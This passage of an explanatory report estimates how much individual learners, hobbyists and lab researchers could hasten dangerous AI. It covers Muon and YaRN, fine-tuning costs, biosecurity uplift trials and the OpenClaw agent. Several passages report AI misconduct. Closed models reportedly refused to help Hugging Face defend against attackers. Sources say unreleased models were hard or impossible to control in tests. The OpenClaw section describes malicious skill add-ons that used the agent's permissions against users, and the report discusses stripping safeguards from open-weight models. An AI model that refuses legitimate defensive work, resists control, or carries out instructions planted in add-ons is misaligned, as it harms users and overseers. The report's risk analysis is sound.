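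Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the technique made the record 1.35 times faster. It also cut the record time for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100. They also used Muon to train a model to the level of the full GPT-2 for $175 of compute.

Jordan was already experienced and had set the earlier CIFAR-10 record himself. He also had help. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, then at MIT, had proposed using a Newton–Schulz iteration, and other contributors improved its coefficients or tested larger models. Muon is also closely related to Shampoo, an optimizer that researchers at Google and Princeton published in 2018.

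### Moonshot makes it work at scale

A 1.35× gain on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 did not show that Muon would help a frontier model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, paid to test whether it would. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) describes two changes that Muon needed.

One was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it, Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but some parameters grew too large during long training runs, and the advantage shrank. The runs in the speed contest were too short for this problem to appear, so ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good there.

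The other change concerned the size of the steps. When Muon orthogonalises a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry in the result has a size of

1 / √max(A, B)

The typical entry in an update is 0.036 for a matrix 768 wide, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 0.012 for one 7,168 wide, as in DeepSeek's largest V4 model. A learning rate that suits a small matrix is therefore too low for a big one. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the typical entry 0.2 in every matrix, about the same as with AdamW. PyTorch, the programming framework, now includes Muon with a choice between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. According to its documentation, developers who choose Moonshot's can reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW.

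Moonshot estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. It then demonstrated Muon by training a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. At that size some attention scores grew out of control, so Moonshot added a further correction, QK-Clip, which shrinks the matrices responsible whenever the scores get too large.

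Jianlin Su, the inventor of rotary embeddings, was at Moonshot by then and wrote an explanation of why the company had chosen Muon. Jordan and colleagues link to it in their description of the software. They also mention that Essential AI, the company of Transformer first author Ashish Vaswani, found Muon especially good when each training step uses a large batch of text. This suits big developers, who use huge batches to keep thousands of GPUs busy.

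Zhipu, another Chinese developer, then used Muon for GLM-4.5 and later for GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in which Muon trains most of the matrices and AdamW trains a few parts, such as the first and last layers. DeepSeek took weight decay and the step-size adjustment from Moonshot. It did not need QK-Clip, because the model's design already keeps queries and keys at a steady size.

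DeepSeek's Newton–Schulz iteration uses Jordan's three coefficients for the first eight rounds. It then runs two more rounds with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring the strengths very close to 1. In the earlier example, both patterns would end within 0.0001 of 1.

Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described another refinement, applying Muon separately to each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side). According to DeepSeek, GLM-5's and Kimi-K3's developers had also found that this worked. DeepSeek also changed the part of the model that processes images so that Muon could train it.

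### What it took to get adopted

Developing these techniques took far less compute than showing that they worked in large models. The table converts GPU hours into FLOP by assuming that an A100 sustains 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an H100 4 × 10^14. The last column ignores the gaming card's limited memory.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| bloc97's first test of a new base | No training | No training |
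| Extending Llama 2 7B to 128,000 tokens with YaRN | 1.7 × 10^20 | 25 days |
| Long-text training for the smallest Code Llama | 2.9 × 10^21 | 14 months |
| Extending DeepSeek-V3 to 128,000 tokens with YaRN | 2.8 × 10^22 | 11 years |
| One run in the speed contest when it began | 8.6 × 10^18 | 30 hours |
| Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter demonstration | 1.0 × 10^23 | 41 years |
| Training the largest DeepSeek-V4 model with Muon | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3,900 years |

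The developers of YaRN and Muon could leave the expensive work to others because they published everything. Anyone could check bloc97's three lines on their own computer that evening, and the speed contest gave Moonshot reason to test Muon. If Peng or Jordan had kept their code private, it would not have affected DeepSeek's models.

Publishing a reimplementation of Muon would not have had this effect, because anyone can copy the original. The software package nequip, which predicts the forces between atoms, contains an unmodified copy of Jordan's Newton–Schulz function. Peng and Jordan mattered because they found something not in the papers they had read. Peng recognised that a theory about neural networks applied to a trick people were discussing on Reddit, and Jordan had spent a long time making training faster before he found Muon. Most people taking a machine-learning course can't make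 such discoveries yet, although some will be able to eventually.

These two cases can't show how often such work succeeds, because they are famous only for having succeeded. Nobody has counted the Reddit posts and GitHub projects from the same period whose ideas were never adopted. Optimizers give some idea of the odds. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW since its publication in 2017, but it was still the usual choice for large language models when Muon appeared in 2024.

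The cases also don't show that the most capable models depend on outsiders' ideas. The companies that have described using YaRN or Muon are mainly Chinese developers of open-weight models, and DeepSeek judged that its V4 model trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. The developers of those closed models may use Muon too, or they may have had something better before Jordan posted it.

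## How much sooner one person's work could bring dangerous AI

Moonshot estimated that Muon halved the compute it needed to train a model. If an outsider's idea saved as much compute for the labs closest to building dangerous AI, those labs might build it sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast they were already improving and how long somebody else would have taken to come up with the same idea.

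### A simple estimate

For a year of one person's work, the expected advance in the date of dangerous AI is

E = p × a × t

Here p is the chance that the work produces something new that works, a is the chance that the leading developers adopt it, and t is the time it saves them. The result is an average across people in the same position. If 9,999 out of 10,000 such people had no effect and one brought the date forward by a day, the average would be about nine seconds.

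For private study, p is close to zero because the techniques are already known. If a developer six months behind the leader adopts a new technique, that doesn't change when dangerous AI arrives unless the technique helps that developer overtake the leader.

The time saved has an upper limit. If better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of r each year, it cuts it by r^t over t years. A new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of g therefore saves, at most, the time that ordinary progress would take to produce the same gain:

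t = ln g / ln r

The table applies this to three gains from earlier in the report: Karpathy's agent-made changes (1.12×), Muon's gain in the speed contest (1.35×) and Moonshot's estimate of Muon's gain (2×). The rates are Ho's best guess of 10× a year and the two ends of his range.

| Gain | Software improves 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | 60 days | 18 days | 11 days |
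| 1.35× | 158 days | 48 days | 28 days |
| 2× | 1 year | 110 days (3.6 months) | 65 days |

A technique is worth less time when the field is moving fast, because the labs would soon have made up the difference anyway.

The real saving is probably smaller than these limits. Labs also get more chips every year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If the compute in the largest training runs grew that fast while software improved tenfold a year, the combined improvement would be 40-fold a year, and a 2× gain would save 69 days instead of 110. Patel and Han also found that new techniques overlap with old ones. And a lab has to test a technique, then often wait for its next big training run to use it.

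### Whether somebody else would have found it

Suppose an outsider publishes a technique in December 2026 that a lab would otherwise have found in June 2027. If the first dangerous system is due in December 2028, the lab will have had the technique for at least 18 months by then either way. The outsider's work gives the lab six extra months of cheaper training, which may bring the system slightly sooner. The full saving of ln g / ln r applies only if nobody else would have found the technique before the system arrived.

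In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* (2019), the AI safety researcher David Krueger described what looked like a consensus that people working on AI safety needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. He thought the best argument for this view was that somebody else would probably do the same work, likely within six months. He had passed up some ambitious capabilities projects himself because of the risk, and each time he saw someone else do the work soon afterwards.

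Krueger's remark can be turned into a rough formula. If rediscovery is equally likely at any moment, and there is an even chance of it within h years, the chance that nobody has rediscovered a technique after T years is

2^(−T/h)

If h is half a year, that is 25% after one year, 6% after two and 0.1% after five. So one person's contribution matters more if dangerous AI is close, since others have less time to duplicate it.

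Two cases support Krueger's view. Meta's team and kaiokendev came up with linear interpolation at about the same time, and three developers found it helpful to use Muon on separate attention heads.

But Krueger wasn't sure the consensus was right. He pointed out that researchers who want to continue their work have a motive to believe it. As far as he knew, nobody had examined the question thoroughly, and he suggested that one to four people spend up to two years studying it if it looked tractable. His abandoned projects are also a small sample, and were probably natural next steps in a crowded field.

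Muon, for example, took much longer. It appeared publicly six years after its close relative Shampoo, although every developer of large models had a reason to want a better optimizer than AdamW. A lab may have had something similar in secret before then.

Some apparent rediscoveries aren't independent, either. Meta's Code Llama team, for example, could have seen bloc97's Reddit post. Once somebody has shown that an idea works, others follow quickly, which makes the first person look more replaceable than they were.

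Another reason for doubt is that skilled people are scarce. If one of them leaves a difficult problem, the person who takes over may be worse at it and has to drop another project.

Whole companies may be easier to replace than their best researchers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them closed, another would probably reach the same abilities within months. However, Amodei also calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race, and he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Staff at a leading lab therefore can't assume that their rivals would have moved as fast without them.

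Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for a small improvement that many people are looking for, but much too short for an unusual idea.

### What lab staff have that outsiders lack

A lab researcher has far more colleagues. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's share-sale filing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that 56% of Anthropic's workforce is technical, or about 3,000 people. Many of them work on products, security or safety, so fewer are trying to make models more capable.

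The difference in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably more than a million. One H100 does about as much training as five of the gaming cards, so OpenAI's total was equivalent to about 8.5 million cards. OpenAI also used this compute for large training runs and answering customers' requests, but 1% of it would still have provided the equivalent of 85,000 cards for small experiments.

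Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. That figure, too, includes the cost of serving customers.

Outsiders can still rent hardware, and a hobbyist is limited mainly by money. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models, or systems such as those that rank social media posts.

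Lab staff also have much more help from AI. Financial Express reports that by August 2026, agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every hour worked by a person. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. More code isn't necessarily better code, and experiments still have to wait for compute, so this doesn't mean research was going 45 times faster.

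Outsiders can also use Claude, but they have to pay for it. By April 2026, Anthropic's monthly internal use of Claude would have cost more at customer prices than the company spent on staff, excluding pay in shares. An outsider who wanted as much help from Claude as the average employee was getting would therefore have had to spend more than that employee's cash pay. The value of Anthropic's internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

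The models that outsiders can pay for are also weaker than the ones inside the labs. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The claim about their power is easy to believe, since Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. If the sources are right, dangerous AI may also be close, which leaves less time for others to duplicate an outsider's discovery.

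Labs also know methods that they haven't published. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure computing clusters to protect its "algorithmic secrets". An outsider can't build on a secret method and may spend months rediscovering one. Publishing it would save no time for a lab that already has the method, although it could help that lab's rivals.

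### The estimate for four people

The following estimates assume that software improves 10× a year, that a typical new technique improves it 1.1×, and that the first dangerous system arrives two years after the technique is discovered. They also assume an even chance that someone else rediscovers the technique within six months.

A technique that gives a 1.1× gain brings the date forward by at most 15 days. The chance that nobody else would find it within two years is one in 16, so the average for an adopted technique is about 23 hours.

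The chances of discovery and adoption are guesses, because nobody has measured them, but course enrolments give a rough idea of the student's chance of discovery. More than 4 million people have enrolled in Andrew Ng's introductory machine-learning course on Coursera since 2012, and only a handful of techniques from outsiders are known to be in large models. Even ten would be one for every 400,000 people who enrolled in this course alone, and Peng and Jordan had done far more than take a course. One in a million is therefore a generous estimate of the chance of discovery for someone who only studies.

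The hobbyist in the table spends a year on original experiments and publishes the results. The academic does the same with a university cluster, which makes it easier to find something and to convince a lab that it works.

The calculation is different for a lab researcher. Software progress of 10× a year is equivalent to about 24 successive gains of 1.1×. If 500 people at a leading lab produce all of its software progress, each of them produces an adopted gain about once every 20 years on average.

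| Person | Chance of a new technique that works, per year | Chance of adoption | Expected advance from a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, studying privately | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.008 seconds |
| Hobbyist who publishes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 8 seconds |
| Academic | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 3 minutes |
| Lab researcher | 1 in 20 | Already included | 1 hour |

On these assumptions, one lab researcher has about as much effect as 500 hobbyists who publish. The student's figure is so small that an error of a factor of 1,000 would hardly matter.

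The other figures could also be badly wrong. The next table changes the assumptions for the hobbyist.

| Change in assumptions | Hobbyist's expected advance |
|---|---|
| None | 8 seconds |
| Software improves 50× a year | 5 seconds |
| Software improves 2× a year | 27 seconds |
| The technique has a gain of 2× | 59 seconds |
| Even chance of rediscovery within two years, not six months | 65 seconds |
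| Dangerous AI arrives in one year | 33 seconds |
| Dangerous AI arrives in five years | 0.1 seconds |
| The chance of discovery is 1 in 100 | 82 seconds |
| Software improves 2× a year, the gain is 2×, rediscovery is slow and the chance of discovery is 1 in 100 | 4.4 hours |

The assumptions in the last row can't hold for everyone. If the academic's chance of discovery were also ten times higher, the same changes would give them an expected advance of 3.7 days a year. 1,000 such academics would then double the labs' efficiency 20 times a year, but the calculation assumes that all software progress together doubles it only once. A few exceptional people could have an effect that large, but it can't be the average.

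For the lab researcher, the speed of progress and the size of each gain cancel out because the calculation divides a year's progress among the staff. The number of people the lab's progress depends on makes more difference. If that number is 50 instead of 500, and rediscovery is slow, each of them brings the date forward by about 3.7 days a year.

A rare success can also have a much larger effect than the average contribution. A technique with Muon's 2× gain would bring dangerous AI about a week sooner under the first set of assumptions, and almost two months sooner if rediscovery were slow. So an outsider like Jordan could have had a bigger effect than most lab employees have in a year, if the leading labs used the technique and didn't already have something as good.

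### What six weeks at Anthropic are worth

A forecast for an entire company gives a rough check on these numbers. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median estimate was that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

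This is surprisingly little, but Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use them in the run that starts in January. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time and compute on later stages of training. If so, the company would lose even less.

The estimates for the four people leave out the benefit of getting a technique early when somebody else would soon have found it anyway. The forecast also helps estimate this benefit. Two to three days is about 6% of six weeks. If a temporary head start carries over at a similar rate, including it would roughly double the figures for all four people. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about their chances of discovery.

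If we divide the delay of two and a half days equally among 5,300 employees, each accounts for 41 seconds, or about six minutes for a full year at the same rate. The earlier estimate for a lab researcher was an hour.

But the division is only a rough guide, because Lifland's figure is for postponing one training run while everyone keeps working. If the staff had stopped work for six weeks, the effect would presumably have been much greater. The 5,300 also include salespeople and safety researchers, and a few people probably account for much of the technical progress. Even among researchers, the effect of losing one person differs from an average share, because colleagues could take over that person's most important work and use the spare compute. AI agents also do much of the work but aren't in the headcount. The figure of two to three days is a model's median result, so the true effect could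 be quite different.

Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. Lifland's figure for the training delay doesn't include this.

The same forecasting model gives much larger effects for a waiting period. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using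 the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind.

Under the first set of assumptions, about 26,000 hobbyists would have to publish for a year to cancel out Anthropic's six-week training delay, and nearly 400,000 to cancel out the 37 days.

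## Adapting, running and releasing models that already exist

The estimates for hobbyists cover only new techniques. A learner can also download an existing model that is close to the best AI in existence, then change it or give it control of a computer.

### What each step costs

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The gaming card would need about 2,300 years to do that much computation, but the finished model is free to download.

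Fine-tuning a finished model takes much less compute than the original training because it uses much less text. The formula C = 6ND applies to both, and N is the same, so the difference in compute depends only on the number of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A learner might fine-tune a model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and go through them three times, for a total of 3 million tokens, or about one five-millionth of the number DeepSeek used.

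Fine-tuning a small model takes even less compute. In December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Fine-tuning it on 3 million tokens takes roughly 5 × 10^16 FLOP. The gaming card could do that in eleven minutes at the speed assumed earlier, though in practice it might take a few hours.

Memory is the harder limit. At 16 bytes per parameter, standard training of this model would need 560 GB, and the card has 32. Hobbyists get around this with LoRA, a method that researchers at Microsoft published in 2021. It leaves each original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

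W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The program needs the full 16 bytes per number only for B and A. It can store the original parameters in about 4 bits each, which takes 20.5 to 24.7 GB for this model, according to the guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B* by Unsloth, a company that makes free software for running and training models. The additions need at most another 5.6 GB, so everything just about fits if the examples are short.

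Running the model without training it is easier. Clubic's *Qwen4 en local* reports that the 4-bit version works on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory and that an RTX 5090 produces about 175 tokens per second, faster than anyone can read. The most heavily compressed versions tend to repeat themselves in a loop.

| Step | What it costs | What skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | Nothing | Almost none |
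| Run a small one at home | A gaming computer | Installing a program |
| Run one of the largest | A rack of data-centre GPUs, or a fee to a company that hosts it | Server administration, or none if somebody else hosts it |
| Fine-tune a small one | Minutes to days on a gaming card | Choosing good examples and testing the result |
| Connect a model to tools | The price of the tokens it uses | Basic programming, or following instructions |
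| Release the result | Nothing | Almost none |

Unsloth's program has a graphical interface for training and running models, so a beginner can fine-tune one without writing code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers, of whom 18% named fine-tuning or customising as a challenge and 27% complained about the cost of hardware. Because the respondents were already developers, the survey doesn't show how a complete novice would do.

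Fine-tuning on a thousand examples can change a model's style, teach it a format or, as with *s1*, bring out reasoning that the original training had made possible. It rarely makes a model much more capable generally, so a hobbyist is unlikely to create an ability that the frontier labs lack this way. The danger comes from who can use an existing ability and what the model has access to when they use it.

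### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The most recent estimate is that the best open-weight model is three months behind publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a broad index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

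Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for early 2026, but six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This suggests that the shortest estimates somewhat understate how far behind open-weight models are.

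The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and that they are losing access to rented GPUs and finding it harder to distil American models. It estimates the gap at up to nine months. None of these comparisons includes the labs' unreleased models.

The strongest open-weight models are also far too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's listed configuration for running it uses at least 64 data-centre chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the real lag might be longer because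 small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

The gap between models that run on home hardware and the best models looks larger now. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 24.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the best models score above 60. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model running on an RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model that Zhipu released in June, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about level with a February 2026 version of Claude on the AI Security Institute's shorter cyber tasks. If Osman is right, models on home hardware will reach that level almost two years after a closed model did.

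That delay gives less protection than it seems to, because anyone can rent a more powerful computer for a few hours. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, it is safer to assume that the public will be able to download a model with a similar ability within a year, unless the developers of open-weight models decide not to release it.

### OpenClaw, an agent that spread in weeks

The best-known accident involving an individual's AI software required no model training. In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released a free personal assistant called Clawdbot, which became Moltbot after a trademark complaint and then OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and connects a frontier model to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to the security company Adversa AI, the model could also use the user's files, email, calendar and web browser, and run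 any program through the command line. The project went viral in January 2026, and over 145,000 people bookmarked it on GitHub within weeks.

Users could extend OpenClaw by installing "skills", add-ons that anyone could upload to a public registry called ClawHub. Criminals almost immediately began uploading malicious ones. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported at least 14 uploaded between 27 and 29 January, many disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. By 1 February researchers had found more than 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The skills' instructions tricked people into installing malware themselves.

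By 1 March the count had passed 1,184 out of about 10,700 packages, or about one in nine, according to Admin By Request, another security company. On Macs the malware copied saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. On Windows it could give the attackers remote control of the computer. A skill runs with all the agent's permissions, so one malicious skill could expose everything the user had connected to the agent.

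According to Tenable, OpenClaw's code also had several flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer, and many people had set up the assistant's control page so that strangers could open it over the internet. The firm SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 installations exposed this way across 82 countries, and an attacker could have taken over more than 50,000 of them. Some exposed pages leaked private messages and the keys that people use to pay for AI models.

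Most of these numbers come from companies that sell security products, but Thailand's national computer emergency team described the same attacks. The numbers cover malicious packages and vulnerable machines rather than victims, so it is uncertain how much people lost, though the losses were clearly far from catastrophic. Human criminals caused the reported damage by exploiting the access that users had given the agent, as criminals also do with browser extensions and phone apps.

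Still, one developer's side project gave a powerful model control of a great many personal computers within about three months, before anyone had properly checked its security. That speed would matter much more if the models were less trustworthy. Steinberger had this influence because he released something people wanted, whereas a student who wrote the same program and ran it on a spare laptop would have put only the laptop's contents at risk.

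### Whether machine-learning skill is what stops an attacker

Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the attacker wants to cause harm. The best evidence on biological weapons suggests that attackers mostly lack things other than knowledge of machine learning, so courses and tutorials may not help them much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the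 usual safety filters.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI did seem to help a little with individual tasks. In the cell-culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed all three core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

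A machine-learning expert who stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model would get a model that answers freely. The participants already had models without filters, and most of them still failed.

This barrier may not last. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the participants' poor lab skills were not the only problem. Models from 2026 do better. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. If they are right, biology is becoming less of an obstacle because the models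 are improving, and an attacker can benefit from that without knowing any machine learning.

Machine-learning skill matters for some specialised biological research. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute trained models on DNA, fine-tuned them on a family of viruses that infect only bacteria, and used them to design new viral genomes. Of the 285 designs the team made and tested, 16 worked. This took expertise in fine-tuning, but also a laboratory able to build and test hundreds of genomes, and people who knew how to run it.

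Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so the practical barriers are lower. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Epoch's researchers were skilled, but the relevant skill was in software security, not machine learning. The AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models nearly finished it, and open-weight models were around seven months behind. The simulation had no human defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

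People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which the institute calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This takes some skill, but once one person publishes a modified model, people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves can use it. Modified versions of many models are already shared, so another version of an old model changes little. The first modified version of a new and much stronger model could matter a great deal.

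Models that refuse less also have legitimate users. When attackers broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, closed frontier models refused to help the company, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises a report by the analyst firm RedMonk. Hugging Face used one of Zhipu's GLM models for its defence instead.

### How responsibility divides

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, and a stranger uses it to attack a hospital. The stranger is most to blame. The hobbyist and the company that released the original model both made the attack easier, and each might say somebody else would have done the same.

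That defence is weaker for the company. Thousands of people can fine-tune a model, but only a few organisations can use 10^24 FLOP to train one. The company also has the staff and money to test for dangerous abilities before release, and knows that it can't take the model back afterwards. It therefore bears most of the responsibility for what the model can do.

The hobbyist is responsible for what they changed. If they changed only the model's writing style, they gave the attacker nothing that the original didn't offer. But if they removed its safeguards and advertised the fact, they took away an obstacle the company had deliberately left in place, and they could foresee that this might interest attackers.

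Responsibility is divided differently for OpenClaw because the weak point was the software's access rather than the model. Steinberger chose what the software could do by default and how the registry worked, while users chose what to connect and whether to leave the control page open. The companies whose models it used had much less influence over these choices.

Governments and companies disagree about how much blame people who release weights deserve. Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models lack adequate protection against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biotechnology. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, mainly over allegations that their developers had improperly distilled American ones. NVIDIA's chief executive publicised a letter against restricting open models,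 and by that weekend 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports that the US government decided against a ban.

### Habits that keep an experiment harmless

A learner can control most of the remaining risk by deciding what to release. A fine-tuned version of a strong new model deserves more thought before release than one of an old model. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so anyone planning to publish a fine-tuned model should first check that it still refuses what the original refused. Learners rarely have a good reason to publish a version whose main selling point is that it refuses nothing.

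An agent should have access only to what the exercise requires. Someone learning how agents work can run one in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) with copies of a few files and a new email account, but without saved passwords, a bank card or family photographs. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* advises treating OpenClaw skills like software from an unknown developer, which is sensible for any add-on that runs with the agent's permissions.

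It also helps to know in advance who could stop the experiment. The owner of a home agent can usually stop it by switching off the computer and cancelling the agent's access keys, unless it has already started something elsewhere. A spending limit restricts what the agent can spend while the owner is asleep and can't intervene, and the agent can be set to wait for approval before it sends a message, deletes a file or pays for something. The company that runs a closed model can also cut off an agent that relies on it, but nobody except the owner can cut off an open-weight model running on the owner's hardware.

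Releasing software removes much of that control. The developer of a popular agent can publish a security fix, but each user has to install it. As the Firefox experiment showed, an attacker with a good model can use the fix to work out how to break into computers that don't have it yet. A developer who expects strangers to use an agent should therefore set up automatic updates and restrictive default permissions before it becomes popular. Published weights can't be updated remotely, and every downloaded copy keeps working after the original page is gone.

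## Moving from study to a job at a frontier lab

A learner who never publishes anything dangerous may still contribute to dangerous AI later by working at a frontier lab. Study builds their skill, and a lab that notices their public work may hire them. They then have access to compute, colleagues and unpublished methods that outsiders lack.

For a typical student, this indirect route probably matters more than studying itself. The earlier estimates were about an hour for a year of a lab researcher's work and 0.008 seconds for a year of private study. Suppose all 500 people behind a leading lab's software progress had taken Andrew Ng's online course, and each worked at the lab for two years. One in 8,000 people who enrolled would have worked there, so the average effect per enrolment would be about one second, which is tiny but over 100 times the figure for study alone.

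### How people get from one to the other

Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon as an outsider, is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). OpenAI could have used Muon without hiring him, because the code was already public. Hiring him gave the company his later ideas, and people outside it can't tell what those have been.

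Other people have kept improving Muon without Jordan. He had used the same coefficients for every round of its calculation, and mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University later worked out the best ones for each round. The record in the speed contest has since fallen to 1.23 minutes.

Labs also recruit through contests, such as OpenAI's Parameter Golf, and through fellowships. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in safety research that requires neither a doctorate nor experience in machine learning. It pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 of compute a month. At the 2025 rental price, one month of that compute budget buys as much computation as the gaming card performs in nine years. Over 40% of the first group of fellows joined Anthropic full-time.

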